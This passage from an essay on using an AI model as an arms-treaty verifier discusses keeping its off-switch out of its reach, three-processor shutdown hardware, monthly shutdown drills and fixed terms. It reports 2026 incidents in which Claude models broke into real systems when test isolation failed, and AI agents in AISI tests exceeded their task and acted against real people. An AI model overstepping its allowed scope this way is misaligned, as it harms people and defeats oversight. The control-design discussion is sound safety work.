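If the verifier can only issue verdicts, B still has to respond to a breach by itself, so the verifier cannot solve the commitment problem as an armed enforcer might. Limiting the verifier to verdicts also achieves little if the treaty attaches automatic penalties to them, because the model's verdicts would then determine the penalties. People should decide how to respond to a verdict of "in breach", and they must have enough time to look at the evidence but not so much that A can finish another training run.

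**Putting the switch out of the model's reach** means no message from the model can affect the equipment that turns it off. The lock should run on separate hardware, and the model should have no part in writing the lock's software or handling the keyholders' messages. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why engineers should test this isolation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet.

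Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three of the cases in which isolation that existed on paper had failed in practice. The scan missed a set of records, so the company discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August, while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

A and B would also have to trust the cut-off equipment. The hardware paper suggests pairing two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. If the verifier worked this way, either state could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. If both processors had to approve a shutdown, either state could block one. Adding a third processor, built by neutral engineers, would avoid both problems if the power went off whenever any two of the three had counted enough valid signatures.

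Shutdown drills would test whether all of this works. Once a month, the keyholders would have to sign an order turning the model off for an hour, at a time that nobody outside the commission knew in advance. Engineers would check that every copy had stopped and that the devices in A and B were still recording. The drills would take the verifier offline for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of its running time.

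A year of successful monthly drills would be limited evidence that the switch is reliable, because a switch that failed 22% of the time would pass all twelve about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 60 successes, as with the hidden test runs, which means five years of monthly drills. Drills also test the equipment better than the keyholders, who know that a drill has no real consequences and may hesitate to sign when the shutdown is real.

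A longer drill could address the states' growing dependence on the verifier. For one week a year, A and B would rely on standby monitoring instead of the model, and neutral engineers would judge a sample of that week's records by hand. Once the model was running again, the engineers could compare its verdicts with their own, which might reveal a systematic error that neither state had any reason to report.

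In 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during a test of hacking ability and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three conditions the institute set for resuming the tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. AISI reported the incident in August and was able to resume most of the work around the start of October. But AISI owned the tests, chose the conditions and decided for itself when it had met them, and no rival state was relying on the results. The verifier's keyholders would have none of these advantages, so they need to agree on the conditions for restarting before anything goes wrong.

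**A fixed end date** is the best way to deal with a verifier that has outlived its purpose, because someone must then justify keeping it. But each renewal gives the states a chance to make demands, so the term should be fairly long. If each state again has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance of a lapse within five years is about 40% with yearly renewals and about 10% with a single renewal at the end. A five-year term for the AI model therefore seems reasonable, with shorter licences that the keyholders can extend during the term. The cap and the recording devices should stay in place after the term ends, so that neither state can free itself from them by refusing to renew.

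The parties should begin choosing a replacement, or deciding that they no longer need one, at least a year before the end date. The date will do little to limit the verifier's term if they depend on it too much. If it also controlled their chips, neither government could safely let the term run out, and they would probably extend it every time.
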